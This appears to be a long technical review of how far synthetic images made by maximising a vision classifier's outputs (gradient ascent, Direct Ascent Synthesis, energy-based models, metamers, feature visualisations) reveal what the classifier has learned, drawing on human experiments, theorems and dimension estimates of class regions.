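Suppose that realistic images vary in 100 of the 3,072 directions around a photograph, and that a network is equally sensitive in all 3,072. Then 97% of its squared gradient lies in the off-manifold directions, where realistic images don't vary, and a gradient step adds mostly static. If training makes the network ten times less sensitive in each of those directions and changes nothing else, that share falls to 23%.

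Adversarial training isn't defined in terms of the data manifold, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce off-manifold sensitivity more than on-manifold sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs on-manifold sensitivity to tell a cat from a dog, but can lose off-manifold sensitivity without doing worse on the training images. They don't prove that training has this effect, but they tested it on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, using adversarial training, random noise and a penalty on the size of the gradient, each at a range of strengths. They estimated the on-manifold directions with an autoencoder, then measured how much the output changed when they perturbed test images in on-manifold and off-manifold directions.

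With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. Increasing the training strength steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Increasing it further reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply.

They also measured how closely the gradients resembled those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. The similarity rose with the strength of the regularisation, peaked while the networks were still accurate, and then declined.

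This is a good explanation of why robust gradients resemble objects, but the theorem and the measurements only concern small changes to photographs. A search that starts from static takes its first steps far from any photograph, where the theorem does not apply. A gradient can also consist of realistic changes without matching the gradient a person's judgement would have. For example, making the grass greener is a realistic change, so a network that raises its "cow" probability in response has a natural-looking gradient even though it uses a bad rule for recognising cows.

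To account for backgrounds, Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into the signal, which carries information about the class, and the distractor, which doesn't. They prove that moving an image along the gradient of the best possible classifier changes only the signal. In a test on MNIST digits, they added a letter "A" unrelated to the label. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. But a background that correlates with the label counts as signal by this definition, so the best classifier for those photographs could still use the grass under the theorem.

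### Noise and pictures from the same kind of model

Noisy samples do not prove that a model has learned nothing visual about a class, because a better search of the same model might produce a picture of it. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produced pictures using three versions of CLIP, all of the ViT-B/32 design, without training anything. Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, later used plain gradient ascent on a CLIP model of that design and got only noise.

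Direct Ascent Synthesis represents the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(resize(P₁) + resize(P₂) + … + resize(P₂₂₄)).

Here P_r is an r by r colour image, so P₁ is a single colour and P₂₂₄ has a separate value for every pixel. Each layer is enlarged to 224 by 224 before the sum, and the tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search changes all the layers at once, over 100 steps, to raise the cosine similarity between the image and a text. At each step it averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each with random noise added and shifted by up to 56 pixels in both directions.

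The results include volcanic eruptions, views of Cambridge on a winter night and national flags. The flags are imperfect but easy to recognise, including details such as the cross on the Swiss flag and the stars on the Brazilian one. A preference for coarse patterns can make an image smooth, but it contains no information about the Swiss flag, so that information must come from CLIP.

Fort and Whitaker also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Optimising the pixels directly gave the usual noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture. They judged the pictures by eye, but they also measured how fast the fine detail in a generated image falls off with frequency, and found about the same rate as in photographs. They don't give similarity scores, so it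 isn't clear whether the pictures would pass the 0.6 threshold that the noise samples reached.

### How the search changes the picture

Splitting an image into layers matters because it changes which images the search reaches first. It removes nothing from the class region, since the finest layer alone can represent practically any image.

Summing layers of different resolutions makes broad shapes and colours grow much faster than static under gradient ascent. A simplified example has two layers, one at full resolution and one a flat grey level, and no tanh. If brightening any of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image raises the score at the same rate, plain gradient ascent on the pixels alone brightens each one by a small amount d. When the grey level is added, its gradient is the sum of all the pixel gradients, so it rises by 50,176d and each pixel brightens by 50,177d in total. If the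 score instead rises with a fine checkerboard of brighter and darker pixels, the positive and negative gradients cancel in the sum, so the grey level doesn't change and the checkerboard grows no faster than before. Layers of intermediate size similarly speed up patterns of intermediate size.

Frequency-based parametrisations rely on the same effect. They describe the image as a sum of waves, and the search adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. If each strength is divided by the wave's frequency before the waves are added up, the division reduces both the gradient for that strength and the resulting change to the image, so a wave's step shrinks with the square of its frequency. If the gradients are equal before the division, a wave with 2 cycles across the image grows 3,136 times as fast as one with 112.

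Smoothness penalties work differently because they change the score that the search maximises. A common one subtracts λ times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixel values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 5,952 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, counting each colour channel separately. In uniform static, with values between 0 and 1, the squared difference averages 1/6, for a total of 992. In a smooth image whose neighbours differ by 0.05, the total is about 15. With λ = 0.01 and ln p(c|x) as the unpenalised score, static with a class probability of 0.9 scores about −10.0, while a smooth image with a class probability of only 0.001 scores about −7.1. The search would therefore favour the smooth image despite its much lower class probability. In practice one would choose a smaller λ, but any such penalty is in effect an image prior.

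Random shifts also change the target, by favouring images that score well in many positions. A pattern of pixels that exploits one exact alignment with the network fails when it moves, whereas a dog that moves ten pixels to the left is still a dog. With shifts of up to 56 pixels each way there are 12,769 possible positions. For a linear score, averaging over all of them shrinks unrelated pixel-to-pixel variation in the gradient by a factor of about 113 and leaves very broad patterns almost unchanged. (The nearly blank CLIP images described earlier, most of which stopped working after a slight crop, would do badly in such a search.)

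### Classifiers trained to model images

Grathwohl and colleagues instead kept the search simple and changed the training. Their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), the energy-based classifier described earlier, gives each image a density proportional to the sum of exp(z_c) over all classes. During training, a noisy gradient search looks for images with a high sum, usually continuing from where an earlier search ended and sometimes starting from fresh static. Training then lowers the sum for these images and raises it for photographs, so if a search ends in static, that static becomes less probable.

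JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for an ordinary network, and its samples had a Fréchet distance of 38.4. When Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and searched for confident "car" images, the ordinary network produced unstructured static, while JEM produced images with visible car features. The search raised the class probability, which doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. Energy-based training must therefore have changed the differences between the logits as well as their shared level, and so changed the car region, or at least the path the search took into it.

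JEM's images were more realistic than those of the adversarially trained network in the same comparison, but JEM is not very robust. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 4.28%. A network can evidently produce car-like samples and still be easy to fool with tiny perturbations.

Jiang and colleagues combine the two kinds of training in EB-JDAT. The network learns to classify adversarial images, to give each about the same density as its original photograph, and to give photographs a higher density than sampled images. Others had tried related combinations. JEAT, from *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), uses adversarial images in energy-based training, and WEAT is based on an energy interpretation of an existing form of adversarial training. The figures below are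 for CIFAR-10, and a lower Fréchet distance is better.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| WEAT, starting images from principal components | 83.36% | 49.02% | 30.74 |
| WEAT, starting images as for EB-JDAT | 83.36% | 49.02% | 177.92 |
| EB-JDAT, best version | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

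EB-JDAT is much more robust than JEM and generates better samples, but its accuracy is 2.5 points lower. Its robust accuracy is below the 75.28% of the best network on the public leaderboard, and Jiang and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for EB-JDAT.

The two rows for WEAT describe the same classifier, with the same accuracy and robustness. Its samples are better than JEM's with one choice of starting images and very poor with the other. The first result comes from earlier work, so other sampler settings may also have differed.

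Two classifiers of almost equal robustness can produce very different images, as a test of EB-JDAT's components shows. A version of the network with only the part that classifies adversarial images had a robust accuracy of 62.96% and a Fréchet distance of 173.53. Matching the densities of adversarial images and photographs raised robust accuracy only to 64.69%, but cut the Fréchet distance to 42.57. Training of the first network collapsed after 41 of the planned 100 rounds, which may have made its samples worse.

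Samplers that follow the density also depend on the shift shared by all the logits, which has no effect on classification. A network might encode much of its information about realistic images in this shift. Its samples would then look good even though its decisions did not use that information.

### From noise to ignorance, and from pictures to the human rule

A classifier may have learned a class even if a search for images of it produces only static. CLIP models of one design, for example, yield noise under plain ascent but recognisable flags under Direct Ascent Synthesis. The static does reveal a real fault, since the model gives high scores to images that people would reject, but a model with that fault can still have learned what a volcano looks like. Even noise from a better search wouldn't show that a model hasn't learned the class. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were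 particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason.

We also can't safely infer a human-like rule from a recognisable picture. One picture doesn't show what else is in the class region, and CLIP still gives static high scores even if a different search finds a flag. The search can even hide a non-human rule. Fort and Whitaker steered theirs away from the text "Optical Character Recognition", because images optimised for CLIP otherwise tend to contain the requested content as written words. A person wouldn't call the word "volcano" on a wall a photo of a volcano, but CLIP may well classify it as one, and the steered images no longer show this.

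Robust networks can also learn the wrong cue. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras and then used it to turn zebras into horses. The translation failed, apparently because the network associated "horse" with blue sky. The picture exposed the cue in this case, but if the horses in the training photographs had usually stood on grass, a picture of a horse on grass would have looked convincing whether the network relied on the horse or the grass.

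Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, compared how pictures look with the evidence a network uses. They trained energy-based classifiers with a setting α that runs from 0 (only classification) to 1 (only modelling the images). They then took pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and moved them towards higher density. The higher α was, the more the shape dominated the texture. But networks trained at α = 0.3 agreed best with people about which parts of a photograph matter for recognising the object, and agreement declined at higher values. So raising α past 0.3 made the pictures more object-like but the networks' use of evidence less human. The ImageNet networks worked on an autoencoder's compressed codes, and the autoencoder may have contributed to how the pictures looked.

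The most direct test is to compare how people and classifiers label the same images. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN to create 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, for example where one classifier's label was "lion" and the other's was "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to create the images matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority vote of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

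The four classifiers must average 50% by design, because people choose between two classifiers' labels for each image. But the design does not guarantee that every classifier scores so close to 50%. If one had shared people's category boundaries, people would have chosen its label for most of its images.

Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they had no part in creating the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Among these classifiers, higher robust accuracy was not associated with significantly better agreement, but all of them came from the top of the leaderboard, and a wider range might have shown a trend. Reznik and colleagues did not include ordinary networks, so adversarial training may still have brought these classifiers closer to human judgement.

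## How well can people judge a classifier by such images?

Reznik and colleagues compared the labels that people and classifiers gave to the same images. Judging a classifier by samples from a class region is harder, because a person has to name what each image shows and then use those images to predict how the classifier will label others. Experiments have tested these two skills separately, and having one doesn't guarantee having the other.

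### Naming images that match a photograph

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested naming. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same activations (internal responses) at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they start from white noise and change it by gradient descent to minimise

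‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖,

where a is the list of activations for the photograph at that stage and a′ the list for the synthetic image. They counted a search as successful only if the activations matched far better than those of two random training images, and if the network gave the metamer the same label as the photograph.

In these networks, a close match at one stage carries over to all later stages, including the class probabilities. A late-stage metamer of a confidently classified photograph is therefore normally in the same class region. It also meets a stricter condition than a sample from plain gradient ascent, because it has to reproduce a real photograph's activations at that stage instead of just reaching a high score.

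Feather and colleagues tested ten standard ImageNet networks, with 21 or 22 people per experiment. People saw an image, then a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons for the object they had seen, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They could name metamers from early stages, which look much like the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. People's answers for these images showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not consistently remind them of some wrong object. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results.

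Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). A sample this small could easily miss a modest trend, but the result is a reason for caution about the link that Salvatore and colleagues saw between robust accuracy and recognisable samples. In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more often.

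Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. Those networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across many networks and stages, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of what makes a late-stage metamer unrecognisable therefore seems to be specific to the network it came from.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by matching one synthetic image to a photograph in several networks at once. The search takes ten steps on one network, ten on the next, and so on, for 40,000 steps in total. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but those matched to four ordinary convolutional networks became recognisable. Other networks gave late-stage metamers the intended class about 42%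 of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Lukas and colleagues scored the images with networks and image-quality measures, but did not run a controlled test on people. Metamers from a group of robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them.

An image that matches a photograph in four networks lies where their sets of metamers overlap. It shows what the networks have in common, but each network still accepts the same noise-like images as before. These clearer images therefore can't replace a classifier's own samples when studying that classifier.

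The method used to make the images can also produce good naming results. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) steer a synthetic image so that its activations at several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class. They asked 58 people to rate or describe the results. When people described an image without knowing the class, their words were much closer to the class name than for images from other methods, with a median gap of more than 0.2 on a text-similarity score. The high scores show that the method makes clear pictures, but because photographs of the class helped shape those pictures, the scores are not evidence of how much of the class region looks like them.

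Even perfectly recognisable metamers would reveal little on their own. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that passed its input through unchanged would produce such metamers without being able to recognise anything.

### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

Experiments on prediction have mostly used units inside a network instead of its class outputs. The unit is usually a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image. Researchers make synthetic images for a unit, called feature visualisations, by gradient ascent on its activation, usually with penalties or other constraints that make the images easier to look at.

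Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* whether such images help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others.

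Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If people either know the answer or guess, and half of their guesses are right, then they knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic references and 84% of trials with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others.

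The test was deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) made it harder for two networks by taking the photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. This small change brought accuracy with synthetic references close to chance, and accuracy with natural references also fell sharply. Someone who has seen the images that activate a unit most may therefore know very little about how it responds to more ordinary ones. Similarly, striking samples from a classifier may reveal little about photographs near the confidence threshold.

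The 2023 study mainly tested whether larger models are easier to interpret. It covered nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With synthetic references, people did significantly better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, but photographs still helped them far more.

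People can choose correctly in the two-choice test without understanding what the unit responds to, which affects such comparisons. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. People could still see the weakly activating references and reject the photograph that resembled them. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from these new baselines, ViT-B/32 does better, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

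Borowski and colleagues' no-reference condition could not have revealed this shortcut, because it also left out the weakly activating images. Participants may therefore have reached some of their correct answers by elimination, with either kind of reference.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The study covered 13,400 responses from 377 people on six transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and four general-purpose models, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the study doesn't show how much the synthetic image alone helped. It does show that a feeling of understanding can mislead, because people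 were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images show what causes a response more precisely than photographs do. Photographs of dogs usually show eyes and faces together, so you can't easily tell from them which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image might contain only eyes.

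Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two versions of it, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered in a different place. One position reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. For each type of reference image, 50 crowdworkers had to say which version activated the unit more.

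People were right 60% of the time without any references, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Two simple rules that use no references reached 63%: choosing the version where the main object is less hidden, or choosing the one where the square covers a more uniform area. The synthetic images therefore helped a little but gave no visible advantage in understanding causes.

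These accuracies apply to inner units, and class outputs might be easier to predict because people already know the name of the class. *AtomEx* (2026) tested class decisions, but with a written rule instead of synthetic images. Participants studied a scorecard that adds up points for recognisable parts of an object, along with six solved examples. They then predicted whether a classifier would answer yes or no for new photographs in three tasks (prairie chicken, beagle and school bus). Their predictions matched the classifier's answers on 60.4% of the 24 photographs (95% confidence interval 56.1% to 64.7%). If people make this many wrong predictions with an explicit rule, we shouldn't expect them to predict a classifier reliably from a handful of pictures that they have to interpret themselves.

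### Does the network treat synthetic images like photographs?

These results may be weak partly because synthetic images produce a high output in a different way from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared the two inside Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They made a synthetic image for each class output and, at each layer, measured the rank correlation between its activations and those of photographs of the same class. This correlation is high when the same units respond strongly to both.

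The similarity measure was rescaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored about 0, so a synthetic "cat" was no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

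Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and textures and still be a good drawing. But the mismatch extended into layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Two images can therefore both be deep inside a class region for different reasons, and a cue that matters in a synthetic image may play no role in photographs. The check covers one network and one popular way of making the images. A method could also pass it and still be unreliable. A method like *VITAL* would probably do better, but partly because it already matches activations to those of photographs.

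Synthetic images can also push an output far beyond its usual range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimised for a model that predicts brain activity. For this image, the model predicted a response in a face-selective area about four times as strong as for a photograph of a face.

Developers can also alter such images on purpose with little or no loss of accuracy, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

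### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about what synthetic images can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every image in pixel space a value between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values, and may use any rule to predict f for other images from this information.

One safe rule is to predict the midpoint between the two values every time. Its error is never more than

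(f_max − f_min) / 2.

By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that f is a neural network, even one trained to fit its data. The same holds if the user knows that f is made of flat pieces, or that it never decreases as a pixel gets brighter. For every such f, another function of the same kind has the same two images and values, and the prediction for that function is wrong by at least this amount on some image.

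An image with just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit computes 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and another computes 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂. Both units give their lowest value, 0, for an all-black image and their highest, 1, for an all-white one, so their visualisations are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second black, one unit gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. Any prediction based only on the visualisations will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

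A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting only whether f is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Success is also impossible to guarantee for neural networks in general, but it can be guaranteed if the user knows that f changes slowly enough from one image to the next. A guarantee also exists if f is constant, or if it is a straight line and the image has only one pixel, but such functions are simple enough to understand without a visualisation.

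Synthetic images may still be useful in practice, because the theorems are only about guarantees. The main theorem is about a prediction's error on the worst image in pixel space, which might be static that no camera will record. It also assumes that the user sees only one image at each extreme, whereas participants in the two-choice experiments usually saw nine. The participants learned something from these images, though mostly about photographs near the extremes.

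### What 200 images can show

Unlike an image that maximizes the classifier's score, random samples let people bound how common a property is among the images that the sampler returns. They don't determine how the classifier will treat any particular new image.

Suppose a person inspects 200 independent samples and recognises nothing in any of them. If a share s of the sampler's output were recognisable, the chance of this result would be

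(1 − s)^200.

This equals 5% when s is 1.49%, so we can be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of the output is recognisable. For n images, the limit is roughly 3/n.

Finding no recognisable images in a set of 200 does not show that their share is zero or even exponentially small. If the share were 1%, a set of 200 would contain no recognisable images 13% of the time. Liu and colleagues' estimates of recall were limited by the same difficulty with exponentially small shares. The upper limit on the share falls only in inverse proportion to the number of images, so showing that fewer than one image in a million is recognisable would take about 3 million images.

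The limit assumes that people never miss a recognisable image. If they notice only half of these images, the limit doubles to about 3%. If people must instead choose from 16 options for every image, they will name on average 12 or 13 of 200 pure-noise images correctly by luck. If 2% of the images were recognisable, the expected number would rise only to about 16, which is well within normal variation. Near-chance performance on such a task therefore rules out that a large share of the images are recognisable, but not that a few per cent are.

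Choosing which images to publish can have a much larger effect. Suppose that a search produces a recognisable picture in 5% of runs, and a researcher runs it 100 times for each of ten classes and prints the best result for each. There is about a 94% chance that all ten printed pictures are recognisable, even though the method fails in 95% of runs. Readers can judge the method only if they know how many images the researcher made and how the printed ones were chosen.

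Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between units hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret and units chosen at random. This is reassuring about the choice of units, but it doesn't test the effect of running a search many times and keeping the best picture.

**Correlated samples.** The 3/n limit also fails if the images are not independent. If 200 images come from ten runs, and the 20 images within each run are near copies, they carry about as much information as ten images. The limit is then 26% instead of 1.5%. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians use an approximate effective sample size,

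n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of images per run and ρ is the correlation between images from the same run. With 20 images per run and a correlation of 0.5, 200 images count as about 19, and the limit is roughly 15%. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, for example, grew most of their 500 volcano images from ten starting images, so the 500 can't count as independent. Leaving long gaps between samples from one run reduces the problem, but it doesn't help if the sampler never leaves one part of the region. Fresh starts can reveal whether this has happened.

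Asking more people about the same images is no substitute for testing more images, because a hundred people can settle whether one picture looks like a dog but not how many other pictures do. When planning their study, Colin and colleagues similarly found that testing more features stabilised whole-model scores more than repeating the test on each feature did.

### Using images to suggest tests

Defenders of these images can argue that they are useful even if they prove nothing, because they may suggest a cue that nobody would have thought of, which researchers can then test by other means. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using synthetic images to explore a network and other evidence to confirm what it does. A single edit can be enough to confirm the cause of one mistake. For example, a classifier wrongly detected a sphere in a scene until a red cylinder was removed.

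Interpretations based on looking at such images still need to be tested. For example, Görgün and colleagues found that the units in a network most relevant to the class "pineapple" seemed to respond to groups of fruit. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show several pineapples together. If so, the network should be less confident about a single pineapple. Erasing all but one pineapple from photographs of groups would test whether the number of pineapples affects its confidence when the rest of the picture stays the same. Comparing its confidence on new photographs of single and grouped pineapples would show how much the number matters in ordinary use.

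The test images should be new, because an idea will usually fit the pictures that suggested it. Even with new images, if a researcher reads 20 false cues into a set of samples and tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be confirmed. Retesting the apparent successes on another set of photographs would remove most of these false confirmations.

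## Can samples measure the dimension of a class region?

A computer can measure samples even when people can't interpret them. Salvatore and colleagues collected up to a million samples per class region and estimated how many independent directions they vary in. The estimates were in the thousands for ordinary networks, compared with 10 to 20 for photographs of one class. They argue that this gap causes adversarial examples, because a region with so many dimensions fills so much of pixel space that every image lies close to it. The measurements show a difference between ordinary and robust networks, but they don't give the dimension of a class region. For ordinary networks, they mostly describe the random noise the searches started from.

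### The participation ratio

The participation ratio is an effective dimension that depends on how evenly the samples vary in different directions. One first finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If the variances along these D directions are λ₁ to λ_D, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

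For images with three pixels, the ratio is 36/12 = 3 if the variances are 2, 2 and 2, and 36/18 = 2 if they are 4, 1 and 1. If all the variance lies in one direction, the ratio is 1.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the directions with non-zero variance. One extra direction with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio, whereas an exact count would go up by one. But even thousands of such directions barely change it. For example, samples with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.00001 in each of the other 3,071 have a participation ratio of 1.06, even though they vary in all 3,072 directions.

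The ratio can also be too high. A circle is one-dimensional, but points on it vary equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is 2. A curve that bends through all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space could have a ratio of 3,072.

### The two-nearest-neighbour estimate

The other measure uses only each sample's closest neighbours, so it is less affected by bends. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each sample, they compute μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to its second nearest.

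If the samples lie evenly around this point in d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. A ball with 1/m of the radius has m^(−d) of the volume, so μ exceeds m with probability m^(−d). If F(μ) is the share of samples with a ratio of at most μ, then

−ln(1 − F(μ)) = d × ln μ.

Plotting the left side against ln μ gives a straight line through the origin whose slope estimates d. If the median ratio is 1.41, for example, the estimate is ln 2 / ln 1.41, or about 2. The median is only 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,072 dimensions.

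The method works well in low dimensions. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues got 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. They also recommend repeating the estimate with fewer points, because the result depends on scale and the dimension is well defined only where the estimate plateaus. For a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate stays at 2 around 1,000 points, then rises with more points as neighbours get close enough for the noise to affect it.

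In high dimensions, the estimate is too low. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) reports estimates of 9.2 for a 10-dimensional sphere with 625 points and 9.5 with 5,000, and an error that grows with the dimension. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), the estimator did best overall on low-dimensional shapes with 500 points, but still had trouble with high-dimensional ones even with 2,000.

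Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their two-nearest-neighbour dimension estimates as lower bounds. The estimates grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples and do not level off even at a million. But the networks rank in the same order at every sample size, so Salvatore and colleagues expect the ranking to hold with more samples.

A stable order may still be wrong, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows for the layers of a network. Nearly all networks consist of layers that stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and such a layer cannot increase the dimension of the data passing through it. Yet the estimates often rise through the early layers, so the estimator must rank some layers in the wrong order. It could do the same with class regions.

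### What Salvatore and colleagues found

On CIFAR-10, samples from a standard network's regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, the ratio for a standard ResNet-50 was over 130,000. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate for the CIFAR-10 photographs was about 24.

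Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, both measures fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks was trained to have lower-dimensional regions. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150. The recognisable images came from some of the lowest-scoring regions. For example, in the network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the participation ratio was 140 for "horse", 133 for "dog" and 80 for "deer".

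Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far each search travelled from its starting static. The average squared distance was close to zero for networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. They found similar trends on ImageNet.

The participation ratio of 10 for photographs is more plausible than the 260 that Fort and colleagues reported earlier for single CIFAR-10 classes. A ratio of 260 would put photographs level with the most robust networks, but Fort and colleagues also found that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance in these photographs. By this reference's own calculation, that limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9², or 121, so 260 can't be right under the usual formula.

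### What static alone would give

To interpret a participation ratio of 3,060, we need to know what pure static would score. Chun and colleagues show that a finite sample makes the ratio too low, approximately according to

1/PR(measured) = 1/N + 1/PR(true),

where N is the number of samples. (Their full formula has a third term for experiments that record only some of the features, which doesn't apply when every pixel value is known.) Uniform static varies equally in all D directions, so its true ratio is D and its measured ratio is D/(1 + D/N).

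With a million images, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These values, calculated for this reference, almost exactly match the published figures for standard networks. By this measure, the samples are indistinguishable from random noise generated without a classifier.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate leads to the same conclusion. By the reference's approximation, a million images of CIFAR-10 static would score about 460, far below 3,072, because even a million images are too sparse to reveal so many dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues report at least 470 for the "frog" region of a network with 43.21% robust accuracy. That region's participation ratio is 3,016. They also plot the variances, which cluster around 0.1 for standard networks, compared with 1/12, or 0.083, for a uniformly random pixel value.

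We should expect this if the searches hardly move. Suppose every finished image is a distance of 1 from its starting static, and all the changes lie along one line, half in each direction. The changes could hardly be spread more unevenly, but the participation ratio would still be about 2,900, because the static's total variance is 256 and the changes add only 1. A short search therefore produces a high ratio almost regardless of the region's shape.

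The measured distances are therefore not independent evidence for the measured dimensions. A search that moves a short distance leaves the static nearly intact, which keeps the participation ratio high. The two measurements would be somewhat correlated even if distance and dimension were unrelated properties of the regions.

### The same region from a different start

The participation ratio of the finished images depends on where the searches start, so it doesn't describe the region alone. Suppose searches for a standard network's "cat" region start from photographs of trucks, which have a participation ratio of about 10 and a total variance of very roughly 190. If each search travels a distance of 1 and the changes are spread evenly over all directions, they add only about 1 to the total variance, and the finished images will also have a ratio of about 10. Starting instead from canvases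 of a single colour, which vary only in their red, green and blue levels, should give a ratio of around 3 or less.

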